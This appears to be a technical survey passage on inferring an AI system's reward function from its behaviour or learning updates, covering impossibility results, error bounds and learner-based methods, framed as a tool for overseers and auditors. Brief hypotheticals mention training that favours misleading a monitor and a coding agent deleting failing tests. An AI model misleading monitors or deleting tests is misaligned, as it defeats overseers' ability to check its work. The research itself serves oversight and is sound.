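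The observer assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise of unknown size, and updates an estimate of R each day. After she has waited six days, the observer is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning the task isn't worth her while. Then she does it. The model can account for the whole sequence only by treating her as extremely noisy, so the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. After nine days, the observer has learned almost nothing about R, and for part of that time was confidently wrong. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate costs weigh so heavily that the task always looks better tomorrow. With this model, the observer never became confident that the task wasn't worth Alice's while.

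A long plan makes small errors in the behavioural model matter more. In the earlier example, a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on day 100. One observer has the right goal but understands the plan imperfectly, and gives each day's action a probability of 92%. Another thinks the person enjoys boring work, and gives each of the first 99 actions a probability of 99.9% and the last one 0.1%. After 99 days, the record favours the wrong goal by about 3,500 to 1, and after day 100 it still does by almost 4 to 1. If the first observer's probabilities had been 98% instead of 92%, the full record would have favoured the right goal by about 150 to 1.

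A model with the right goal might be expected to predict the details of real behaviour better, because those details contain clues to the goal. For example, the way someone studies can show that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this expectation is reasonable but not certain, because language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on the tree structure of grammar, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real. They suggest judging a model mainly on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. If an overseer hopes to prevent what happens on day 100, those predictions may come too late.

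### Telling mistakes from goals

The hyperbolic model helped because Steinhardt and Evans already knew that people procrastinate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't learn both an unfamiliar system's reward and its characteristic mistakes from its behaviour alone.

They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if together they produce the observed policy. The CoinRun agent, for example, may combine a reward for reaching the right-hand end with a competent planner, or a reward for getting coins with a planner that only ever looks for them at that end. Both descriptions predict the same action in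 every level, wherever the coin is.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could output the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so a longer record can't help. This ambiguity goes beyond what remains under a correct behavioural model, which an observer can reduce by watching the same agent in other environments. Whatever policy someone chooses based on an inferred reward, some compatible reward function makes their loss at least half the largest loss possible.

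The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that pass this test:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the observed policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for exactly the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner maximises the immediate reward.
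- The agent gets −1 for exactly the action it takes and 0 for any other, and its planner minimises the immediate reward.

Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy and a few lines of code, so each is close to this minimum. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude them, and it can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in any sensible explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the policy is unchanged and the program is barely longer. An agent that pursues R competently is then about as simple as one that wants the opposite of R and goes wrong at every step.

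The result depends on a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is about people, whose biases vary in strength from case to case and whose cultures disagree about what counts as rational.

The conjecture is less secure for a trained AI system. Running its training code on the training levels with the training reward reproduces the policy, and together these may be much shorter than a list of the network's weights. So the training process and reward might form one of the shortest explanations of the policy. This wouldn't solve the overseer's problem, because the absurd explanations would be about equally short. The training explanation would also describe the CoinRun agent as a bad coin-seeker, which hides how competently it runs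 to the right.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Langosco and colleagues make one when they define an agent as a system whose trajectories score well on some reward function. This definition rules out the incompetent coin-seeker. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead looks for these assumptions in behaviour on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows.

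Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, comes to a similar view in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it is still wide open. Better prediction doesn't help, because the table already predicts perfectly. The observer also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to decide what to discard from their behaviour and what to keep as evidence of their goals. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He says simple error models have worked so far in narrow domains where people are roughly rational.

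He is concerned with machines that must do better than the people they learn from. An overseer needs the same distinction to predict how a more capable successor will behave. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, the error model determines whether the overseer expects the successor to stop deleting such files or to delete them more effectively.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues take it for granted that the observer has a behavioural model from somewhere, and ask how accurate it must be. They compare what the system does with what the model says a system with the true reward would do. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let D be its average over the states that the system visits. If θ\* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones,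 then

expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

So as the model improves, the bound on the squared error falls in proportion. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Under this condition, an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues consider the condition natural, but they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They also assume that the data determine one true reward function.

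They bound D for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor:

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where γ̃ is the observer's discount factor and γ\* the system's. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this gives 9.1. For comparison, the divergence between always taking one of five actions and choosing at random is only 1.6. The bound is linear, as promised, but too loose to reassure anyone in this example.

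The experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward shrank in every case as the behavioural model approached the real behaviour. In three grid worlds, the demonstrator either underestimated how often its moves would go wrong or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues also used recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. These results are limited to tasks with one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. With several unknown weights, an error in the behavioural model can also make one objective look more important and another less.

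Their negative result does not assume log-concavity. For any environment with continuous actions, any record and any behavioural model, there is a system arbitrarily close to the model for which the squared error exceeds half its maximum. Suppose the observer records one action, 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assumed model links high actions to a θ near 1. The real system behaves like the model except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the probability density of its actions is a billion times higher within an interval of width 10⁻¹² around 0.9. Actions in that interval still have a total probability of only about a thousandth, so the system remains close to the model. But the recorded action is now overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, while an observer using the assumed model infers that θ is near 1.

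Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the recorded actions. That assumption is fair for people playing a game, but it may be less safe for an AI system whose developers reward it for looking harmless to a monitor, because such training would favour any bias that misleads the monitor.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't say whether log-concavity should hold in typical cases. Their main disagreement is over how to measure error. Two sets of parameters can be close together but give opposite rankings of policies, or far apart but give the same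 ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore remove potential shaping, redistribution and scale from both reward functions before comparing them. The resulting distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the two reward functions give the same ranking of all policies.

Both views can be right about the same system. Suppose that action A is worth 0.02 more than action B. A Boltzmann-rational system with β = 1 would choose A 50.5% of the time, but the real system has a slight bias towards B and chooses A 49.5% of the time. With unlimited data, the observer infers that A is worth 0.02 less than B. The divergence D is about 0.0002 and c is about 0.25, so Hong and colleagues' bound on the squared error is 0.0016. The actual error is 0.04, and its square equals the bound. By their measure, a tiny error in the model has caused a tiny error in the reward. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the distance is 1, the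 largest possible, because the inferred reward function ranks the wrong action higher.

The measure an overseer needs depends on the question. If the overseer wants to know how much the agent cares about A, the right answer is "hardly at all", and the observer's estimate is close to that. If the overseer wants to predict what a more capable agent with the same objective would do, the estimate needs the right sign, because such an agent would choose the better action almost every time. In either case, the risk of a wrong inference is greatest where the recorded choices are close to even, which the overseer can check in the log before trusting any preference inferred from them.

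## Using a system's own learning as evidence of its objective

The half-trained scalar machine had a gain of 2.5, and an observer who assumed the controller was optimal inferred q/r = 1.25 instead of the true value of 3. Suppose the observer could also see that the gain was still rising as it passed 2.5. If training moves the gain in whichever direction lowers the true cost, the optimal gain must be above 2.5, so q/r must be above 1.25. This lower bound is correct, and it requires assuming only that the machine was improving.

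*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general problem. In its example, Bob, who speaks only French, watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't ask about the rules, but he can see how Alice's play changes, and if he works out what she is trying to achieve, he may play better than she does. The mistakes a learner corrects also show what it wants to avoid. The approach suits systems that are suboptimal because their training is unfinished, but trained systems can be suboptimal for other reasons.

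### Inverting a policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner evaluates its current policy π₁ and then switches to a new one,

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q₁(s, a)),

where Q₁ is the soft action-value of taking action a and following π₁ from then on. A maximum-entropy system has a policy of the same form, but it values actions by what its final policy would earn. A learner values them by what its current, worse policy would earn, so its choices reflect the mistakes it still expects to make.

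For example, suppose a learner can take a reward of 0.6 now or continue to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10. It starts by choosing at random, so it would pick the 0 half the time, and continuing is worth only about 0.51. After one improvement, it nearly always picks the 1 over the 0, but it still takes the early reward 71% of the time. A fully trained system would take it only 5% of the time. An observer who treats the new policy as final infers that the early reward is 0.99, but one who knows that the learner started at random can calculate what continuing was worth to it and correctly infer 0.6.

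Jacq and colleagues prove that two successive policies are enough to recover the reward function up to potential shaping. One reward function that explains the improvement is

R̄(s, a) = (1/β) [ log π₂(a | s) + γ · expected KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in the next state ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The observer has to know both policies exactly, as well as β, γ and the transition probabilities. In a grid world that met these conditions, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. A policy trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum.

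An observer who sees only actions must first fit a policy to the record from each stage of learning, then look for one reward function that explains all the improvements, allowing a different shaping term for each. Jacq and colleagues tested this with four kinds of learner, giving the observer 1,000 state–action pairs after each update. The observer always assumed the update rule above. It also assumed a β of about 1.4, although the soft learners and the scoring used about 3.3.

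| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy improvement, as assumed | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and about as well in the fourth, although only the first learner followed the assumed learning rule. The method therefore seems to work even when its assumption about how the system learns is wrong, at least in a small grid.

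The method was less reliable on simulated robots. The robots learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the observer saw 2,048 steps from each update. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.40 to 1.54 on three robots but −0.99 on Hopper. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded. They chose PPO partly because it keeps the policy fixed while collecting a batch of data, and they say the problem is harder when the learner updates after every action.

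### Reading the reward off a gradient step

Learning often makes a policy temporarily worse. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore don't require steady improvement. They assume that the learner moves its policy parameters along the gradient of its expected return, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights w. The return is then the same weighted sum of discounted feature totals. Let G be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which feature total j rises with policy parameter i. If Δ is the change in the parameters after one update and α is the learning rate, then

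Δ = αGw.

Each row of G gives one linear equation for the weights. Suppose the scaled update Δ/α is (3, 1) and the rows of G are (1, 0) and (1, 2). The first equation is w₁ = 3 and the second is w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so w₂ = −1. The learner seeks the first feature and avoids the second, whose weight is a third as large in magnitude. If the observer assumes a learning rate twice the true one, the inferred weights are (1.5, −0.5), which rank all policies in the same order as the original weights.

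The same method finds the true ratio for the scalar machine, whose only policy parameter is its gain. At k = 2.5, raising the gain lowers the total squared distance at a rate of 0.222 and raises the total squared effort at a rate of 0.278. With r = 1, one update therefore raises the gain by α(0.222q − 0.278). If the observer knows α and sees the gain rise by 0.389α, it can solve for q and get 3. If α is constant but unknown, the observer can use a second update at a different gain to solve for both α and q.

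If the learning rate α changes during training, an observer who assumes it is constant can get the relative weights wrong, as well as their scale. Suppose the two equations in the first example came from successive updates of a policy with one parameter, and α halved in between. An observer who assumed a constant α would scale the updates to 3 and 0.5 and get weights of (3, −1.25). Ramponi and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each update, alternating between estimating the rates and the weights until both settle. This can't work for a policy with one parameter, because each update adds one equation and one new unknown. Policies with many parameters supply more equations per update.

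With several updates, the observer solves all the equations together by least squares, which gives a unique answer only if the combined matrix has full rank. Potential shaping can prevent the matrix from having full rank, because it shifts every policy's return equally and so leaves the gradient unchanged. If the features can express such a shaping term, the observer can't learn the term's weight by watching the learner for longer.

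The observer must usually estimate G from trajectories, and errors in that estimate bias the inferred weights. In a problem with one feature, suppose the true G is always 1 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. As the number of updates grows, the least-squares estimate converges to 0.8 times the true weight. With several features, errors of different sizes would also distort their relative weights. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that more updates can't remove this bias and only more trajectories from each policy can. A single continuous trajectory supplies very little data per policy if the system updates often.

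In Ramponi and colleagues' experiments, the bias had little effect. They used a grid with five areas whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, one update was enough to recover the weights. When the observer had to fit the policies to behaviour instead, the method also recovered the weights of learners that used Q-learning or soft updates, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the one learner that followed the policy gradient. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a good reward function for Hopper, where the learner used PPO, which doesn't follow the plain gradient. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the recovered reward worked but led to slower learning.

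All these observers analyse a stored record. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes an observer that works in real time. Its motivating example is an adversary's radar that keeps adjusting its settings. The observer receives each setting the radar tries, along with a noisy gradient of the radar's reward at that setting, and uses these to estimate the expected reward for every setting. The method can also track a reward that changes over time, but it requires gradients, which an overseer who sees only a system's actions does not have.

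### When the policy changes are hidden

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use only states and actions, and represent the reward with a neural network instead of a list of features. They assume that the observer sees every state and action, that the learning rate is small and known, and that the agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. They write its update as

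change in policy parameters = α γᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

An observer that knew the change and the gradient could solve for the reward. To estimate them, the observer groups successive trajectories into bundles, assuming that a slow learner's policy hardly changes within a bundle. It trains a network to reproduce the action frequencies in each bundle, and treats the difference between successive networks as the learner's update. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so the observer uses only the last layer, where this problem is smaller. Finally, it trains the reward network to make the equation hold across the whole record.

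As written, the update credits an action only with the reward immediately after it. The standard form of REINFORCE also credits it with all later rewards. If the observed agent used the standard form, the observer's network would tend to learn how much reward follows a state rather than the reward in that state.

The size of the bundles involves a compromise. A small bundle gives noisy action frequencies, and a large one mixes policies that differ. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the fitted policy by

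4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T is their length, |Π| is the number of possible policies, δ sets the confidence level and ε is the most that the policy changes from one trajectory to the next. In their experiment B was 15 and γ was 0.999, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. Suppose that over the 5,000 trajectories of the experiment, an agent goes from choosing evenly among three actions to nearly always choosing the best one. Then ε must be at least 0.00013, and the first term alone is more than 7. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for this experiment.

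The method nevertheless worked in a test where the agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal with a reward of 20, over squares with penalties of 2 to 5. The observer saw 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each, in 333 bundles. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on the true reward, compared with 57.5 for the agent itself. When the observer modelled the agent's policy with 32 hidden units, twice the agent's own number, the score fell to 46.9, and with an extra layer it was 52.2. The method therefore depends to some extent on guessing the agent's architecture. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward function. Estimates varied most for squares that the agent seldom visited.

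These 5,000 trajectories all began in the same corner. An overseer with one long trajectory could cut it into stretches and bundle those, but would then have to distinguish changes in the policy from changes in the situations the system faces.

### Simulating the learner

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) infers an agent's reward function without using policy parameters. The observer has a list of candidate reward functions and a model of how the agent learns, and simulates one learner for each candidate. After each observed trajectory, every simulated learner updates its policy using the rewards its candidate assigns to that trajectory. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to adjust each candidate's probability according to how well its learner predicts the next trajectory.

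Their simplest example has two actions, each equally likely to yield an apple or a banana. A fully informed agent has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices give no evidence of which fruit it likes. A learner doesn't yet know that the actions are equivalent. Suppose it raises its estimate of an action's value by 1 after getting a fruit it likes, and lowers it by 1 after getting one it dislikes. With β = 1, after getting an apple, an apple-lover repeats the action 73% of the time and a banana-lover 27% of the time, so an apple-lover is 2.7 times as likely to repeat it.

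A learner's behaviour can distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, leaving B earns 1 under R and 1.8 under R′, but both reward functions lead to identical behaviour in a finished system. They lead to different behaviour in a learner with β = 1 whose estimates all start at zero and move fully to each new result. If this learner leaves B in its first run, it will do so again in its second with probability 0.73 under R and 0.86 under R′. Giles and Chan tested the general case with four reward functions that differ only by shaping. Over 500 trajectories, the observer became certain of the right one when β was 5, while a stationary agent gave it no information. The observer can learn from these differences because it knows the learner's starting estimates. Soft policy improvement and exact gradient steps don't help, because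 shaping leaves both unchanged.

A learner isn't always more informative than a stationary agent, however. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, a Q-learner revealed more about its reward function than a stationary agent did when β was 2, but less when β was 10.

In the same grid, an observer who was wrong about whether the agent was learning barely raised the probability of the true reward function, which was still close to its starting value of 4% after 181 trajectories. This happened both when the observer mistook a learner for a stationary agent and when it made the opposite mistake. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. Giles and Chan varied λ, which controls how much a learner relies on the rewards it receives rather than its own estimates. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the probability of the true reward function reached at least 20% whenever the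 observer assumed a value between 0 and 0.8. Every agent in these tests was simulated, and the candidate lists were short enough for exact calculation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can guarantee from weaker assumptions about how the agent learns.

### Deployed models with frozen weights

Many deployed AI systems don't learn in the way these methods require. If a developer freezes a language model's weights before release, every parameter update during use is zero. A system that is still training but has converged makes almost no updates. Its gradient equation is then Gw = 0, which both w and −w satisfy. The observer therefore can't tell what the system seeks from what it avoids without again assuming that it has reached an optimum.

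An observer might not notice that a policy is not changing. Suppose a frozen policy picks an action 73% of the time and each bundle contains 225 such choices. The observed frequencies in two bundles will typically differ by about 4 percentage points through chance alone. An observer who treats each difference as an update will infer a reward function from noise, so the overseer should first test whether the policy is changing.

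The methods are better suited to a system that is still training, whether before or after release, but there they recover the reward that drives the updates, which may not be the system's effective objective. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so "coin" and "end of level" would have identical columns in G, and the updates would determine only the sum of their weights. If the developers then moved the coin in a few levels, the updates would identify the coin as what is rewarded, even if the agent still ran to the end. Developers already know the training reward, so the inference would be more useful to an outside auditor who can watch a system change but doesn't know what its owner is rewarding.

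The auditor would also need to know the training algorithm. Adam, a widely used one, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters with steady gradients move by similar amounts. With Adam, the scaled update in the first example would be about (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). An auditor who didn't account for this would get weights of (1, 0) from the equations and wrongly conclude that the second feature didn't matter.

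A model can change its behaviour as text accumulates in its context window, the input it works from, even when its parameters are fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers systems that improve at a task in this way, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with fixed parameters that perform better as the context grows longer. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that large language models learn this way.

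We know of no work that extends reward recovery to learning within a context window. Giles and Chan's approach looks the easiest to adapt, because it needs only a rule for how experience changes behaviour, not access to parameters. But the rule would have to describe the role of reward correctly, and recent evidence casts doubt on whether it would. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, giving them records of past attempts and the rewards those attempts had earned. Flipping the rewards, randomising them or leaving them out hardly changed how much the models improved. Shuffled or corrupted records of the attempts worked as well as real ones.

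If a model improves regardless of the rewards it sees, its improvement is poor evidence about which rewards it values. Suppose a model in the fruit example tends to repeat whatever action is already in its context. Giles and Chan's observer would count each repetition after a fruit as evidence that the model likes that fruit. If apples happened to come up more often, the observer would grow confident that the model wanted apples, even though the fruit had not affected its choices.

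## What can be proved when the observed system is still learning

The methods of Jacq, Ramponi, Giles and their colleagues all need a rule for how the observed system learns, but an overseer may know only that the system ends up doing well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can prove from assumptions this weak. In their setting, the system does all its learning in one episode of T steps, without resets, and sees the reward for each action. The observer sees only states and actions, and gives a new estimate at every step.

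The paper's theorems are meant to describe a person, such as a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. They also hold for any AI system that meets their assumptions, but the paper has no experiments and doesn't test whether a trained system does.

### Two models of a learner

In the simplest version there is only one state. The system can choose from the same actions at every step, and each action a always earns the same reward R\*(a).

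The first model is the no-regret learner. Regret here is the reward the observed system would have earned by taking the best action at every step, minus what it did earn. Liu and Zhu's theorems instead concern the observer's regret. If the system's regret over T steps is at most f(T), and f(T)/T shrinks towards zero, then its average regret per step does too. Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats this as a weak form of rationality, because an agent that always chooses the best action also satisfies it. So do simple algorithms such as exponential weights, which gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total payoff so far. For three actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound on the algorithm's regret over 10,000 steps is 0.021 per step.

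The second model, the Boltzmann learner, chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using its current reward estimates instead of the true rewards. Its largest estimation error at each step, summed over the episode, is at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The estimates become accurate, but β stays fixed, so the choices stay noisy.

No system fits both models unless all its actions are equally good. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 ends up taking three actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. By the formula, the second action is worth 1.25 less than the first and the third 1.95 less, so the learner loses an average of about 0.45 per step forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that a rising β could model exploration, but their theorems keep β fixed, so their results for Boltzmann learners concern systems that never stop making mistakes.

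When the environment has several states, the no-regret model compares the system with the best policy run from the start of the episode. An early mistake that the system can't reverse adds to its regret at every later step. If an agent deletes a repository it needs, its regret may grow linearly however well it works afterwards. The Boltzmann learner estimates action values instead of rewards, and its estimates for a state improve with more visits to that state.

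### Three measures of error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways and sum each over all steps. The best-response distance is the reward someone would lose by taking the action that the estimate ranks highest. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the Boltzmann policy for the estimate with the one for the true rewards. The strictest measure is the largest difference between any action's estimated and true reward.

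Suppose the true rewards are (1, 0, −1) and the observer estimates (1, −1, 0). The estimate identifies the best action correctly, so the best-response distance is 0. With β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.15, because the two policies disagree only about actions that the system seldom takes. The largest error in any single reward is 1.

The table shows which measures an observer can keep sublinear, so that the average error per step goes to zero. The entries are the same whether there is one state or many.

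| Measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-response distance | Possible | Open |
| KL divergence | Impossible | Open |
| Largest error | Impossible | Possible |

For the open KL entry, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a total error of order β√(|A|T) with one state, where |A| is the number of actions. With several states, they conjecture β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

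Whether the observer reports at every step or only at the end matters little, because a guarantee for either implies one for the other. Converting in one direction weakens the guarantee by at most a factor of log T. Converting in the other doesn't weaken it for most measures, but weakens it by a factor of |A| for best-response distance if the observer may not randomise.

### Why no-regret behaviour doesn't determine the rewards

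The impossibility proof needs only a system that always takes the same action, say the first of three. This system has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0, 0), and none if they are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The record is identical in both cases, so the observer's estimates are too. But the two reward functions differ by ⅔ on the first action, so any estimate's errors against the two add up to at least ⅔. Over T steps, the observer's total error is therefore at least T/3 for one of them, a bound that grows as the record gets longer.

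The proof works for any two reward functions under which the first action is best, even if neither makes every action equally good. Take (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), and suppose that a coding agent's three actions are to repair a failing program, to ask for help and to delete the failing test. When it can't repair the program, an agent with the first reward function would ask for help, and an agent with the second would delete the test. As long as every program is repairable, both agents can produce the same log.

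The published proof for the KL divergence has a small gap, because it applies an inequality about probabilities to the reward functions. The conclusion still holds, since the Boltzmann policies for the two reward functions also differ by a fixed amount.

A system that takes the best action from the first step has nothing left to learn, so its behavior shows only which action is best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that ordinary learning algorithms can be just as uninformative. Their example, for the one-state problem with random rewards, is explore-then-commit, which picks actions at random for roughly the first T^(2/3) of T steps and then always takes the one with the highest average reward. With T = 10,000, it explores for about 460 steps. Its regret is sublinear and it tries every action many times, but its random choices don't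 depend on the rewards, so the record shows only which action had the highest average reward.

Economists who make the same assumption accept a set of possible answers instead of one. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much bidders in search-advertising auctions value what they bid for, assuming only that the bidders use some form of no-regret learning. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) notes that a low-regret assumption can't identify a bidder's value uniquely, as an equilibrium assumption can.

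The same reasoning gives limits for the one-state problem. Suppose a system takes three actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the first action is best, and the average regret is at most 0.05. If the other two are worse by Δ₂ and Δ₃, then

0.2Δ₂ + 0.1Δ₃ ≤ 0.05.

The second action is at most 0.25 worse than the first and the third at most 0.5 worse, but all three may be equally good. The inequality puts no limit on how bad an action is if the system never takes it. An overseer who sees that an agent never deletes tests learns that the agent wouldn't gain much by deleting them, but can't tell whether the agent is indifferent to doing so or strongly averse to it.

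### Copying the last action

An observer of a no-regret learner can still find the preferred action. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the system's most recent action and 0 to all others. Anyone who acts on this estimate repeats the system's choices one step late, so they lose at most 1 more than the system does, because there is nothing to copy on the first step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total best-response distance is therefore at most 1 + f(T). For the exponential-weights learner, this bound is about 211 over 10,000 steps.

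This estimate has the same form as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 only for the action it takes. The estimate does well because best-response distance tests only the top action. It gives a reward of 0 both to asking for help and to deleting the test.

With several states, the observer copies the last action that the system took in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. This allows for only one lost reward per state, so the bound holds only where a first mistake loses little reward. For example, the first action might lead permanently to one of two rooms, only one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. A system that enters the right room has no regret, but the observer has to give its first estimate before seeing that choice, and someone who acts on a wrong estimate loses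 a total reward of about T.

### Reading rewards from frequencies

A Boltzmann learner keeps taking its worse actions, so their frequencies carry information. Let p(a) be the fraction of steps so far in which the system took action a. The averaging estimator finds the reward function whose Boltzmann policy has exactly these probabilities. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

R(a) = (log p(a) + log Z) / β,

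where Z is the formula's denominator, the sum of exp(β R(a)) over all the actions.

Z is unknown, but it adds the same amount to every reward, and no choice depends on such a constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the constant by assuming that the rewards add up to a known number. If that number is zero, log Z must equal minus the average of the logarithms, and

R(a) = (1/β) [ log p(a) − average of log p over all actions ].

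Suppose the system has taken three actions 70, 20 and 10 times. The logarithms of the frequencies are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, with an average of −1.42. With β = 1, the estimated rewards are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. With β = 2 they are half as large, because smaller differences in reward produce the same frequencies when the system is more sensitive to reward.

The estimator cannot produce an estimate while any action is missing from the record, because it would need the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. The guarantee therefore counts only the steps after the system has taken every action at least once. An action with a probability of 0.001 still has a 5% chance of being missing after about 3,000 steps, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the wait may be long when there are many actions. The wait may never end for a language-model agent, which can write any of an enormous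 number of commands.

### How large the error can be

The proof bounds the error in three steps. Chance makes the observed frequencies differ from the probabilities that the learner used, averaged over the record. After n observations, with probability at least 1 − ε, this difference stays below

√( 2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / n )

for every action. Choices in one trajectory depend on earlier ones, but this step doesn't need them to be independent. It needs only that each choice, given the past, follows the learner's current probabilities.

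The learner's average probabilities also differ from its final ones, because its early estimates of the rewards were wrong. This difference is at most (β/2) f(n)/n.

The logarithm then converts errors in probability into errors in reward. Raising a frequency from 0.70 to 0.71 changes its logarithm by 0.014, while raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 changes it by 0.41. The proof allows for this by dividing by κ, the smallest probability of any action in either the observed frequencies or the final policy. The result is

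largest error ≤ (2/(κβ)) √( 2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / n ) + (1/κ) f(n)/n.

With three actions, T = 10,001, ε = 0.05, β = 1 and n = 10,000, the first term, for sampling error, is about 1.06 if κ = 0.1 and about 106 if κ = 0.001. If f(n) = √n, the second term adds 0.1 when κ = 0.1 and 10 when κ = 0.001. If κ stays fixed, both terms shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the total error over the episode grows roughly as √T.

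Even the smaller figure is too large to be useful here. In the example with counts of 70, 20 and 10, the second and third rewards differ by only 0.69, so a bound of 1.06 couldn't establish which is larger.

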